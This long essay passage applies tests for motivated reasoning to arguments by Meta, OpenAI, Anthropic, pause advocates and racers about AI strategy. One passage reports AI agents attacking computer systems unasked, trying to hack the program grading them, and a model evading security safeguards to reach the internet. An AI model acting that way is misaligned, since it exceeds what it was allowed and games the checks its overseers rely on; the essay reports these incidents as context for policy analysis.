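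Marta's colleague can learn more by watching how her confidence changes when one of her reasons fails. If he shows her that open models don't help defenders much and she becomes less sure of openness, her confidence depended partly on that reason. If she produces a replacement and remains exactly as confident, her confidence probably came from something other than the reasons she gave.

People may also stop investigating as soon as they can defend the option they favour. In Lewis's example, a supporter of global poverty charities argues that these charities also benefit the far future, and adds that trying to help the far future directly is very speculative. The supporter usually stops there, without showing that the long-run effects of poverty charities are any less speculative, or that these charities help the far future more than animal charities do.

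Everyone has to stop their analysis somewhere, and an indirect approach can be better when direct estimates are poor enough. But Lewis suggests also checking whether a new reason has changed what advocates recommend. If the far future is now the main reason to support animal charities, their supporters should look for the animal projects that do most for the far future, which probably aren't the ones that most help animals today. Yet they usually recommend the same projects as before. Similarly, if Marta now favours openness mainly because it helps defenders, she should probably want to start by publishing the models that are most useful for finding and fixing software faults. If her list hasn't changed, security may not be her real reason.

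### Which idea came first

Another sign of bias is that people's conclusions depend on which idea they met first. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person meets the evidence doesn't affect her final odds. So if people who discovered the opera before they thought about human welfare are more likely to agree with Oliver than people who did the reverse, Lewis takes this to suggest that one of the groups is biased, though it doesn't show which.

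In two experiments on real American ballot proposals, Little and Nunnari tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people saw information. In the first, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans saw a reason for or against a proposal and were told which party's politicians supported it. Their own party's endorsement influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason. But the endorsement had no more effect when they saw it before the reason than after, so there was no sign that party loyalty had changed how they read the reason. They may have trusted their party's judgement rather than been biased.

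In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour put their chance of voting for the proposal about 7% higher than people arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start. People can also remember information better because of its place in a sequence, but Little and Nunnari reduced this problem by always giving the endorsement or the assigned side either first or last.

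They tentatively suggest that motivated reasoning may be most common among politicians and activists, who spend much of their time arguing. Williams (2023) disagrees that party loyalty matters so little, and argues in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* that it biases how people think about politics. But the second experiment supports another of the charity director's claims, that people who are always asked to defend one cause can come to believe in it more than they should. Staff who write briefings for an organisation committed to open models or to a pause are in the same position.

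Outside an experiment, order is harder to interpret because nobody assigns people their first idea. People who join an open-source company may already have had good reasons to believe in openness, and they may learn things there that outsiders don't know. Lewis suggests checking claims of insider knowledge against related questions with known answers, such as whether insiders have correctly predicted how expert opinion would change. He also suggests looking at who changes their mind. If the better thinkers tend to leave one camp for another, that is evidence for the camp they join.

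But Lewis warns that this evidence can also mislead. He had the impression that more people moved from global poverty to the far future than the reverse, and that those who favoured the far future were better informed. This might be because the arguments for the far future were better, or because most people hear about global poverty first and only unusually well-informed people hear about the far future at all. Suppose 1,000 people initially favour open release and 100 favour a pause, and 10% of each group change sides after hearing the other's case. A hundred people will move towards a pause and only ten towards openness, even though both cases are equally persuasive.

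One commenter suggested that surprise is a simpler sign, because someone who honestly found that funding the opera was best for human welfare ought to be surprised. An advocate who treats it as obvious that one alignment strategy is best on every criterion may not have noticed how unlikely that is, though she may also have been surprised years ago and got used to the idea.

Each of these signs is useful only if motivated advocates show it more often than honest ones do, and Lewis gives no figures for this. Suppose 90% of motivated advocates and 60% of honest ones would produce new reasons on demand. If Marta's colleague thought there was a 50% chance that she was motivated, seeing her do this should raise his estimate to only 60%. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, unless they all had the same innocent cause, such as a job that requires her to defend openness.

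### Being right about many unrelated questions

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) that partisans should doubt that their side is right about everything. Americans' political opinions form two clusters, although many of the issues have little to do with each other. The right level of tax, for example, doesn't depend on whether gun laws reduce crime. Someone who agrees with her party on all of these issues must think that her side is reliably right about them, which implies that the other side is reliably wrong. Joshi argues that it is hard to find a plausible psychological explanation for being reliably wrong. Ignorance would make people's answers random, not consistently wrong.

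A partisan could reply that the questions are related, since people who value liberty highly may reasonably oppose both high taxes and gun control. This reply works better for moral questions than for factual ones, because valuing liberty isn't evidence about crime rates. She could also say that she got her opinions from people with good track records, but if those people were wrong about something fundamental, she could be wrong about many things at once.

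One side can be wrong on most disputed questions without being unreliable in general. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, one camp is right 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44 questions, and the better camp will be right on 32 of them. The other camp will be right on only 12 of the 44, or 27%, although it does better than chance overall. Its record is worse on disputed questions because these exclude every question that both camps answered correctly.

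This answers Joshi's puzzle about how one side could be wrong so often, but it doesn't justify believing that one's own side is always right. Even a member of the better camp has only a 73% chance of being right on each disputed question, and about a 20% chance of being right on all of any five. She also has to work out whether her camp is the better one, and members of both camps will tend to think theirs is.

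The argument applies to AI strategy only where the questions are separate. Someone who believes that AI will soon be extremely dangerous has a reason both to favour a pause and to oppose publishing the most capable models. That belief gives her much less reason to think that a pause would be easy to enforce or would cost the economy little. If she believes those things too, she should check whether she has evidence for each or is just agreeing with her allies.

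### Accusing people and testing critics

If Marta's colleague finds signs of bias, telling her may not help. Lewis points out that people can nearly always return the accusation. Eleanor can say that Oliver's long involvement with the opera has biased him, and he can reply that she is biased by too narrow an idea of the good. He may also insist that he supported the opera only after an honest comparison. Lewis thinks most such claims are mistaken, but it is hard to show which ones.

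The accusation also tends to depend on what the accuser already believes. In the worked example, a report of a clean sweep suggested bias only to someone who doubted that the strategy was dominant. If Marta's colleague favours a pause, he may assume that supporters of openness are motivated and supporters of a pause are honest. A report of a clean sweep for openness would then raise his estimate that openness is dominant from 10% to 12%, while an identical report for pausing would raise his estimate for pausing from 10% to 50%. He would become more confident in a pause only because of how he had classified the speakers.

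The same tests apply to a strategy's critics as to its supporters, and to the person judging them. A critic may claim that open release is worst for safety, security, the economy and the distribution of power. If the rankings on different criteria are unrelated, a strategy is as unlikely to come last on all of them as to come first on all of them. It would also be odd for informed people to support open release if it were worst on everything. They might do so out of self-interest, or the critic might have overlooked its advantages.

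The critic may also have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer can't withdraw published weights, and that single flaw could make open release worse on several criteria. Marta's colleague should ask the critic to show how the flaw affects each criterion, just as he would ask Marta how a single advantage could make openness best on all of them. He should also ask what evidence would make the critic admit that openness was better on even one criterion, and whether the critic would accept the same answer from Marta.

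## Company arguments: open models, early development and safety at the frontier

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each argued that a strategy that suits their business would also make AI safer. This overlap alone is weak evidence of bias, because a company whose strategy damaged its business would soon have to change it, so almost any company still in business has a strategy that is good for its owners. It is more useful to follow each argument over several years and see whether its conclusion changed when the evidence changed or when the company's commercial position changed.

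### Meta and open models

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. In a July 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release was good for developers, for Meta and for the world, and that it was safer than the alternatives. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (Nolan, 2025) reports his claim that openness would give more people the benefits of AI, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and help society use the technology "more evenly and safely".

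Much of this follows directly from publishing the weights. Developers can adapt the model to their needs and don't have to rely on a single supplier. Meta gains influence when developers build on its models, and it loses little by giving them away because it doesn't depend on selling access to them. Zuckerberg said this himself, so it isn't suspicious that openness is good for both developers and Meta.

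The safety claim is harder to defend, because criminals can use open models too. Openness is safer only if outside scrutiny prevents more harm than misuse causes, and that balance may shift as models become more capable. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that it might not be safe to release a model openly after a significant change in capabilities.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Over the following year the company released some models openly and kept others proprietary, including its large model Muse Spark. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with the release, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful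 AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

If Meta had been cautious in 2025 only because its models were so capable, it should have been more cautious a year later, when they were better. Nolan suggests commercial reasons for the return to openness: Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, its investors wanted reassurance, and openness would distinguish it from rivals that kept their best models closed.

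However, new evidence could also explain the change. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had released open models that were nearly as capable as the best American ones. If criminals can already download a model about as capable as Muse Spark 1.2, Meta adds little danger by releasing Muse Spark 1.2, although the same release might have added a lot a year earlier.

These explanations are hard to separate because they usually predict the same behaviour. A model that trails its rivals is safer to give away, since similar ones are available, and it is also cheaper to give away, since fewer people would pay for it. A model that is far ahead is both riskier and more valuable. Only the last two rows of this table would reveal which consideration decides:

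| Kind of model | If danger decides | If commercial value decides |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, low value | Release | Release |
| High risk, high value | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| High risk, low value | Keep closed | Release |
| Low risk, high value | Release | Keep closed |

Muse Glimmer probably belongs in the first row, so its release is weak evidence of Meta's reasons. A better test would be a small model that few customers wanted but that could help someone make a dangerous virus. If Meta kept that model closed, its safety assessment would clearly be affecting its decisions.

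Before testing a model, Meta could also publish which results would stop it from releasing the weights. This would make its reasons easier to check and leave it less room to adjust its view of the danger once it knew whether a release would be profitable.

The 2025 statement is weaker evidence of honesty than an advocate's admission of a drawback usually is. Nolan thought at the time that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases, and a company planning that has a reason to mention the danger.

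### OpenAI and the case for building early

In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the blog post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman considered whether AGI would arrive early or late, and whether takeoff, the period in which AI improves from human level to far beyond it, would be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early arrival and a slow takeoff.

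A slow takeoff would be safer because people would have more time to solve problems as they appeared. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* quotes Altman's reasons for also wanting AGI early. He thought short timelines made coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

A compute overhang is existing computing power that a developer could suddenly use to make an AI system more capable. If AGI arrives while chips are scarce, its developer may need most of the available chips just to run it, and can't make it a thousand times larger until more are made. If it arrives when chips are cheap and plentiful, the developer could expand it almost at once. In an online discussion of Obsolete's article, one commenter imagined the price of computing falling 256-fold over twenty years, or halving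 every two and a half years. Computing power that costs $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion.

If this argument is right, a company that wants to build AGI quickly is also doing the safest thing. That is convenient for OpenAI, but the argument depends on chips being scarce, so outsiders can check whether the company acts as if that scarcity matters.

A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Obsolete* doubted that he would raise so much, but pointed out that even 1% of that sum would nearly double what the world had spent on chip-making equipment the year before. Altman had said that scarce computing power would keep takeoff slow, and he was now trying to end the scarcity. *Obsolete* later added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth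 up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

Several people in the discussion defended the plan, arguing that an overhang consists of unused chips, and that if each new chip went straight into running AI, capabilities would rise gradually and developers would see failures as they appeared. They said the first AGI would also find fewer easy ways to gain power, because weaker AI systems would already be protecting computer networks and doing research. A commenter who worked on AI chips said manufacturers design them for particular kinds of model, so a very different future system might not run on them. Another thought the plan was largely aspirational, and that any part of it that went ahead would have happened anyway.

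A critic replied that faster progress can't always mean a slower takeoff. If all the next century's technical progress happened overnight, we might have AGI tomorrow, and takeoff would be extremely fast. So anyone who wants to increase the supply of chips must explain what else would slow takeoff down.

The defence also has a gap, because a company that runs a million chips to answer customers' questions could reassign many of them to a more powerful system. The point about specialised chips would help the defence only if that system had a very different design from current ones.

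A commenter on the 2023 post described when it would make sense to speed up. Suppose that building AI faster now costs one year of preparation, but gains g years later on, when the dangerous systems are closer and easier to study. If a later year is v times as useful as a year now, speeding up is worthwhile only when

g × v > 1

For example, if it gains half a year and later years are twice as useful, the two effects cancel out. The commenter thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. But nobody has measured g or v, so someone who wants to build quickly can easily choose values that make doing so look safe.

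Altman may have changed his mind about overhangs between 2023 and 2024. That would be reasonable, but it would remove one of his two reasons for thinking an early arrival was safer. The other was that short timelines make coordination easier, which Obsolete found far from obvious. If OpenAI remained just as confident that building early was safest, overhangs probably weren't a large part of why.

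### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic builds frontier models and argues that doing so can make the whole industry safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), starts from the idea that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy, tell the public about the risks, and argue for suitable laws.

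It can also influence its rivals through competition. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the race to the top.

The benefits claimed in this argument are more believable because they all come from one cause, having one of the best models. A company with such a model can study the newest dangers, legislators have a reason to listen to it, and rivals have a reason to worry about losing staff and customers to it. In 2023, Altman made a similar point about research when he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

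A leading company has more influence over others, but Amodei admits that it also accelerates the field. So he defends Anthropic's strategy as best overall without claiming that it is best on every criterion.

The argument also supports being near the front more strongly than it supports being first. In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to join two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate, especially since Anthropic could encourage good practices from second place.

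Staying slightly behind the frontier is therefore an obvious alternative to leading, just as a six-month delay is an alternative to immediate open release. One commenter on an earlier defence of Anthropic asked why a company slightly behind the frontier couldn't develop automated safety tests or methods of controlling AI. To justify leading, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured either.

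CA23, a user of the forum LessWrong, describes the strategy less favourably in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026). CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors to do alignment research. Anthropic would then continue to superintelligence, hoping to use it for some decisive action. CA23 objects that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month, which wouldn't leave much time for research.

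CA23 also gives six arguments in Anthropic's favour, including that commercial success brings policy influence, that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that its strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. If that risk is large, though, the harm from speeding up the field could outweigh all the benefits.

Much of the case for Anthropic therefore depends on Amodei's estimate that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei has to think this, because nothing else would justify the strategy. The belief could be motivated reasoning, but it may also have come before the strategy. Amodei writes that he formed this view of the risks before Anthropic existed and that it led him to found the company. As with Marta, he could be making the same argument today in either case.

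### Calls to slow down

Amodei has changed his mind about the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so trying to learn about dangerous AI from them felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

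By September 2026, two things had convinced Amodei that AI companies should slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

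This is a good sign, because his recommendation changed when his stated reason against slowing down stopped applying. But his view of Anthropic's role didn't change, and in November he wrote that the company's strategy remained the same even though everything was happening faster. Faster progress might make a leading company's influence more valuable, but it also makes accelerating the field more harmful, so he needed to weigh the two again.

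In the September essay, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He writes that coordinating the pace of development would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

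If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead by definition, which is partly why the slowdown seems to win on every criterion. But it also delays AI's benefits for everyone. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he hopes that slowing down would gain an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous. If the cures also arrived a year or two later, many people would die waiting for them. The slowdown may still be worth it, but it does worse on benefits forgone than not slowing down.

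Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier? Not Dario Amodei*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but clearly secondary to his commercial ambitions. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. He also argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic. For instance, the company wants the government to require testing that it already does. He doubts that evaluators can stay independent if AI companies' funders pay them, or if they earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn and hope to work there.

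A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still be good policy. If the company adopts a practice because it thinks the practice is right, a law requiring it will naturally burden rivals more. So the better test is whether Anthropic asks for rules stricter than its own conduct. It did so at least once after Karpf wrote, when Amodei suggested in November that companies should be legally required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones, while Anthropic itself would try a wait of only 14 days. This doesn't fully answer Karpf, because a rule that slowed everyone might still help a company that was ahead.

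In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) accuses Anthropic of doing too little to change the race it says it can't stop. He argues that people who take it upon themselves to build superintelligence have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. Amodei's November essay partly responds to such criticism by asking for laws that would bind every frontier company. But he also calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims, and someone who already thinks a halt undesirable may be too quick to conclude that it is infeasible. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

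Anthropic's lobbying can also be checked for consistency. In October somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices, and critics objected that it would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the draft left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, still thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such terms. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have listened to the critics or wanted this all along. The next bill Anthropic supports should show more clearly how much the principle matters to the company.

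### What accepted costs show about motive

Amodei's main defence against charges of self-interest is that Anthropic has often given up money for safety. In October he replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine company actions that seemed to conflict with its ideals. The list included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

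*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply. He said that the deals and research spending were ordinary business from before his call for a slower pace, and that the company had needed more flexibility than its old commitments allowed. He accepted that it could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill. He then listed choices that had hurt Anthropic but were good for safety, including supporting California's AI safety law, applying strict filters against biological misuse, delaying the release of its model Mythos, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In his view, these far outweighed Calvin's examples.

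A costly choice is evidence of concern for safety only if a company that cared about nothing but profit would have been less likely to make it. Suppose Marta's colleague thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or only about profit, and that a company of the first kind would have a 60% chance of accepting a particular cost. After seeing the company accept it, he should conclude:

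| Chance that a profit-only company would accept the cost | Chance that this company cares mainly about safety |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 5% | 92% |

The size of the sacrifice matters less than whether self-interest could also explain it. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices involved substantial sacrifices and doesn't think any of them were schemes, but he believes other considerations forced several of them. Forced choices belong in the first row and are not informative.

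Some sacrifices may also bring in business. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard the company's warnings about its models as marketing. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly, and two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Amodei counts the delay as a sacrifice, but it may also have been advertising, as a cynic could argue.

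The race to the top makes this problem worse. According to Amodei, responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them. Karpf notes that AI companies offer leading engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, so a practice that attracts such people could be very profitable. The better the race to the top works, the more reason a purely commercial company has to behave responsibly, and the less anyone can infer about Anthropic's motives from its good behaviour. That would be very good for safety but would weaken Amodei's defence.

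Amodei and Calvin also each chose examples that suited their argument. To judge the company fairly, an outsider would need a list of every conflict between safety and revenue. If Anthropic had given up revenue for safety nine times, that would be impressive out of ten conflicts, but out of ninety it would suggest that the company usually chose the money.

Even a complete list would mostly be evidence about greed. A founder may also want his life's work to have been a good idea, and giving up revenue for it might strengthen that wish, because learning that the sacrifices had been for nothing would be painful. So Amodei could be sincere about safety and still overrate Anthropic's strategy.

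### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

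The reason a company delays training affects what the delay shows about its motives. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Even a company that cared only about profit might stop after that. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, so that delay is somewhat better evidence of concern for safety. But Anthropic could also have had commercial reasons, since voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections and Congress was likely to regulate the industry.

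The timing is also ambiguous. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. By announcing the delay after the sale, Anthropic avoided any risk that the news would reduce the amount raised, but it now had public shareholders who might object to losing six weeks.

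The delay may not slow dangerous AI by much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about one day for every two and a half weeks of delay, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

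The same group expects the 14-day wait before using new models for research to do more, although it sounds like a smaller step. Their median estimate is that if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. So a large sacrifice by a company can have little effect on the danger, and less than a smaller sacrifice would.

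The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve its safeguards. Fixing a serious weakness in that time could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Amodei says the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it published beforehand what progress would satisfy it, outsiders could see whether it kept to that standard when doing so meant falling behind rivals.

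## Arguments for pausing, racing and technical research

Campaigners, academics and independent researchers usually have less money at stake than AI companies, but they may have jobs, reputations and years of work invested in a strategy. Anyone who doubts the companies' arguments should be just as critical of arguments for pausing AI, racing to build it or studying how it works.

### Ruling out every other plan

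In *The Three Filters*, Amadori (2026) argues that any plan for surviving superintelligence must avoid three disasters: all-out war between nuclear powers, a misaligned AI that kills everyone, and permanent rule by whoever controls the winning system. He thinks racing invites all three. Even successful alignment research, he argues, would prevent only the misaligned AI, because a rival country might still attack before the system was finished, or a government might seize it. He concludes that the only solution is for countries to coordinate closely enough to slow or stop progress towards superintelligence, and for the public to widely understand the danger.

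Amadori remarks that it is convenient for technical people to believe in plans that let them carry on with their work. His own conclusion is convenient in the same way, since he works for ControlAI, which campaigns for the coordination he recommends. A LessWrong commenter on *The Three Filters* complained that he seemed to think everything failed except an agenda that readers could donate to.

But Amadori doesn't claim that coordination is best on every criterion. He calls it very difficult, and he doesn't say it would be cheap or bring AI's benefits soonest. He claims that the other plans fail a minimum requirement. A buyer can likewise reject a car without brakes, however cheap and comfortable it is, and choose one that isn't the best on any criterion.

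Such a claim is much less surprising than a clean sweep. Suppose there are six strategies and three filters, and each strategy has an independent 50% chance of passing each filter. A strategy passes all three with a probability of (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. The chance that exactly one of the six passes them all is

6 × 1/8 × (7/8)⁵ = 38%

By comparison, the chance that one of six strategies comes first on three independent criteria is 1 in 36. However, the result depends heavily on how strict the filters are:

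| Chance of passing each filter | No strategy survives | Exactly one survives | Two or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 50% | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 80% | 1% | 9% | 90% |

An advocate who chooses the requirements can often make her favourite plan the only one that meets them. She can raise the standard if two plans pass and lower it if none do.

War, extinction and dictatorship are reasonable things to want to avoid, but Amadori also had to decide what counts as failing. He calls any plan that gives way to competitive pressure "completely useless". A plan that halved the risk of extinction but did nothing about war would fail his test, even though it might make survival much more likely. He also tests most plans one at a time. Alignment research can't prevent a war, but people can do research and negotiate a treaty at the same time, and Amadori thinks safety work would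 be much more feasible once countries had coordinated.

The favoured plan has to pass the same filters. One commenter asked whether a ban would give way to competitive pressure as easily as everything else, since a single secret project could break it and the winners would be people willing to defy international law. A defender replied that governments that understood the danger would treat such a project almost as a declaration of war. When asked what would happen as more countries and private groups became able to build superintelligence, the defender accepted that a ban wouldn't work indefinitely but thought it would gain decades. That may be a good reason to support a ban, but if lowering the risk for a few decades is enough to pass, alignment research might pass too.

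### A halt and its admitted costs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

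They list the drawbacks of a halt. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that governments could abuse their new powers, though they think the current path is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They say a halt would also help with war, misuse and unemployment. It isn't suspicious that one policy would help with all three, since more capable AI would make each of them worse.

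The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five more years at this rate, a permitted training run could match one that needs 243 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues propose the ban even though they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". If they had only wanted to make the treaty attractive, they would probably have left the ban out.

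They argue that a halt is best overall, but they also rely on a minimum requirement, that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Other people suggest much stricter requirements. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI with bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

The treaty might not meet either standard. Suppose a superintelligence built in secret had a 90% chance of causing extinction. The treaty would have to keep the chance of a successful secret project below about 11% to keep the risk below 10%, and below about 1 in 90,000 to match the bridges. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their enforcement measures would work. If every strategy fails the requirement, people can't use it to choose between them and have to ask which strategy carries the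 least risk. Scher and colleagues make this comparison when they argue that racing is more dangerous than a halt.

### Harmful whether or not it works

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do harm in several ways. Alignment researchers would have no new models to study, so false theories would go unchallenged. Development would move to countries that hadn't joined. When the pause ended, AI might advance dangerously fast. If every country did take part, the global authority that enforced the pause might become a permanent tyranny. Belrose thus finds a pause bad for research, security and liberty, which looks like the reverse of finding one strategy best on every criterion.

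Belrose's objections to a pause look less suspicious once each is matched to the situation in which it applies. If some countries ignore a pause, there is no all-powerful global authority to fear. Belrose explained that she thought a pause would risk tyranny if it worked and have harmful side effects if it didn't, so she didn't need all of her objections to hold at once.

Judging by her estimates, tyranny was Belrose's most important objection to a global pause. She put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a pause succeeded, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 1–2%. On those figures, a pause would add at least fifteen times as much risk as it removed, even if it eliminated the risk from misalignment. Someone who put tyranny at 5% and misalignment at 20% would probably favour the pause, whatever they thought about its effects on research. Belrose also accepted that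 an enforced pause might help alignment research, so she didn't count everything against it.

One critic replied that the proposal was for governments to start monitoring computing power and then negotiate lasting rules, and that nobody was proposing a brief halt by a few countries followed by a return to unlimited development. The critic also argued that a treaty can be useful without a world government, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship.

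A sceptic objected that the great powers kept their own nuclear weapons, and that nobody had effectively banned a technology so powerful and profitable in the last 150 years. The critic cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was an exact parallel. CFCs had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage, so that ban is weak evidence that countries would give up superintelligence. But it shows that a treaty can work without a world government, and Belrose's argument is weakest if such a treaty is possible for AI.

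### Racing and the cost of holding back

Supporters of national racing argue that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks only the advantage from nuclear weapons might be comparable. On this view, the United States must build superintelligence before China does, and hoping for cooperation may be naive. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

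In this argument, racing is the best choice for the United States whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gains by racing, and if China races, the United States must race to avoid defeat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know this, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the system is finished. It might hold off if it didn't understand the stakes, but the racers assume that governments do. It might also hold off if it didn't know about the project, but so large a project would be hard to hide. Or it might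 hold off because it expected to win, but then the race must be close and its rival can't count on winning.

Racing would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and losing control of something that could defeat a superpower would be a disaster for the country that built it. Even if its makers kept control, they might have enough power to end democracy at home. The dangers to peace, control and liberty all follow from how powerful the racers expect superintelligence to be, so it isn't suspicious that racing does badly on all three.

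Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Here is an example with invented values for the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4p to the United States and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above 2/3. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while China held back would be worth more than 4, and the United States would do better by racing whatever p was.

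Holding back is risky even in a trust dilemma, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. The more decisive superintelligence is, the worse that result. If that result were worth −8 instead of 0, the United States would have to be 91% sure that China was holding back to justify holding back itself. But a race between the two might end in nuclear war or extinction. If such a race were worth −6 instead of 2, the required probability would fall back to 67%. So even if superintelligence is decisive, the choice to hold back also depends on whether a race would be nearly as bad as losing one.

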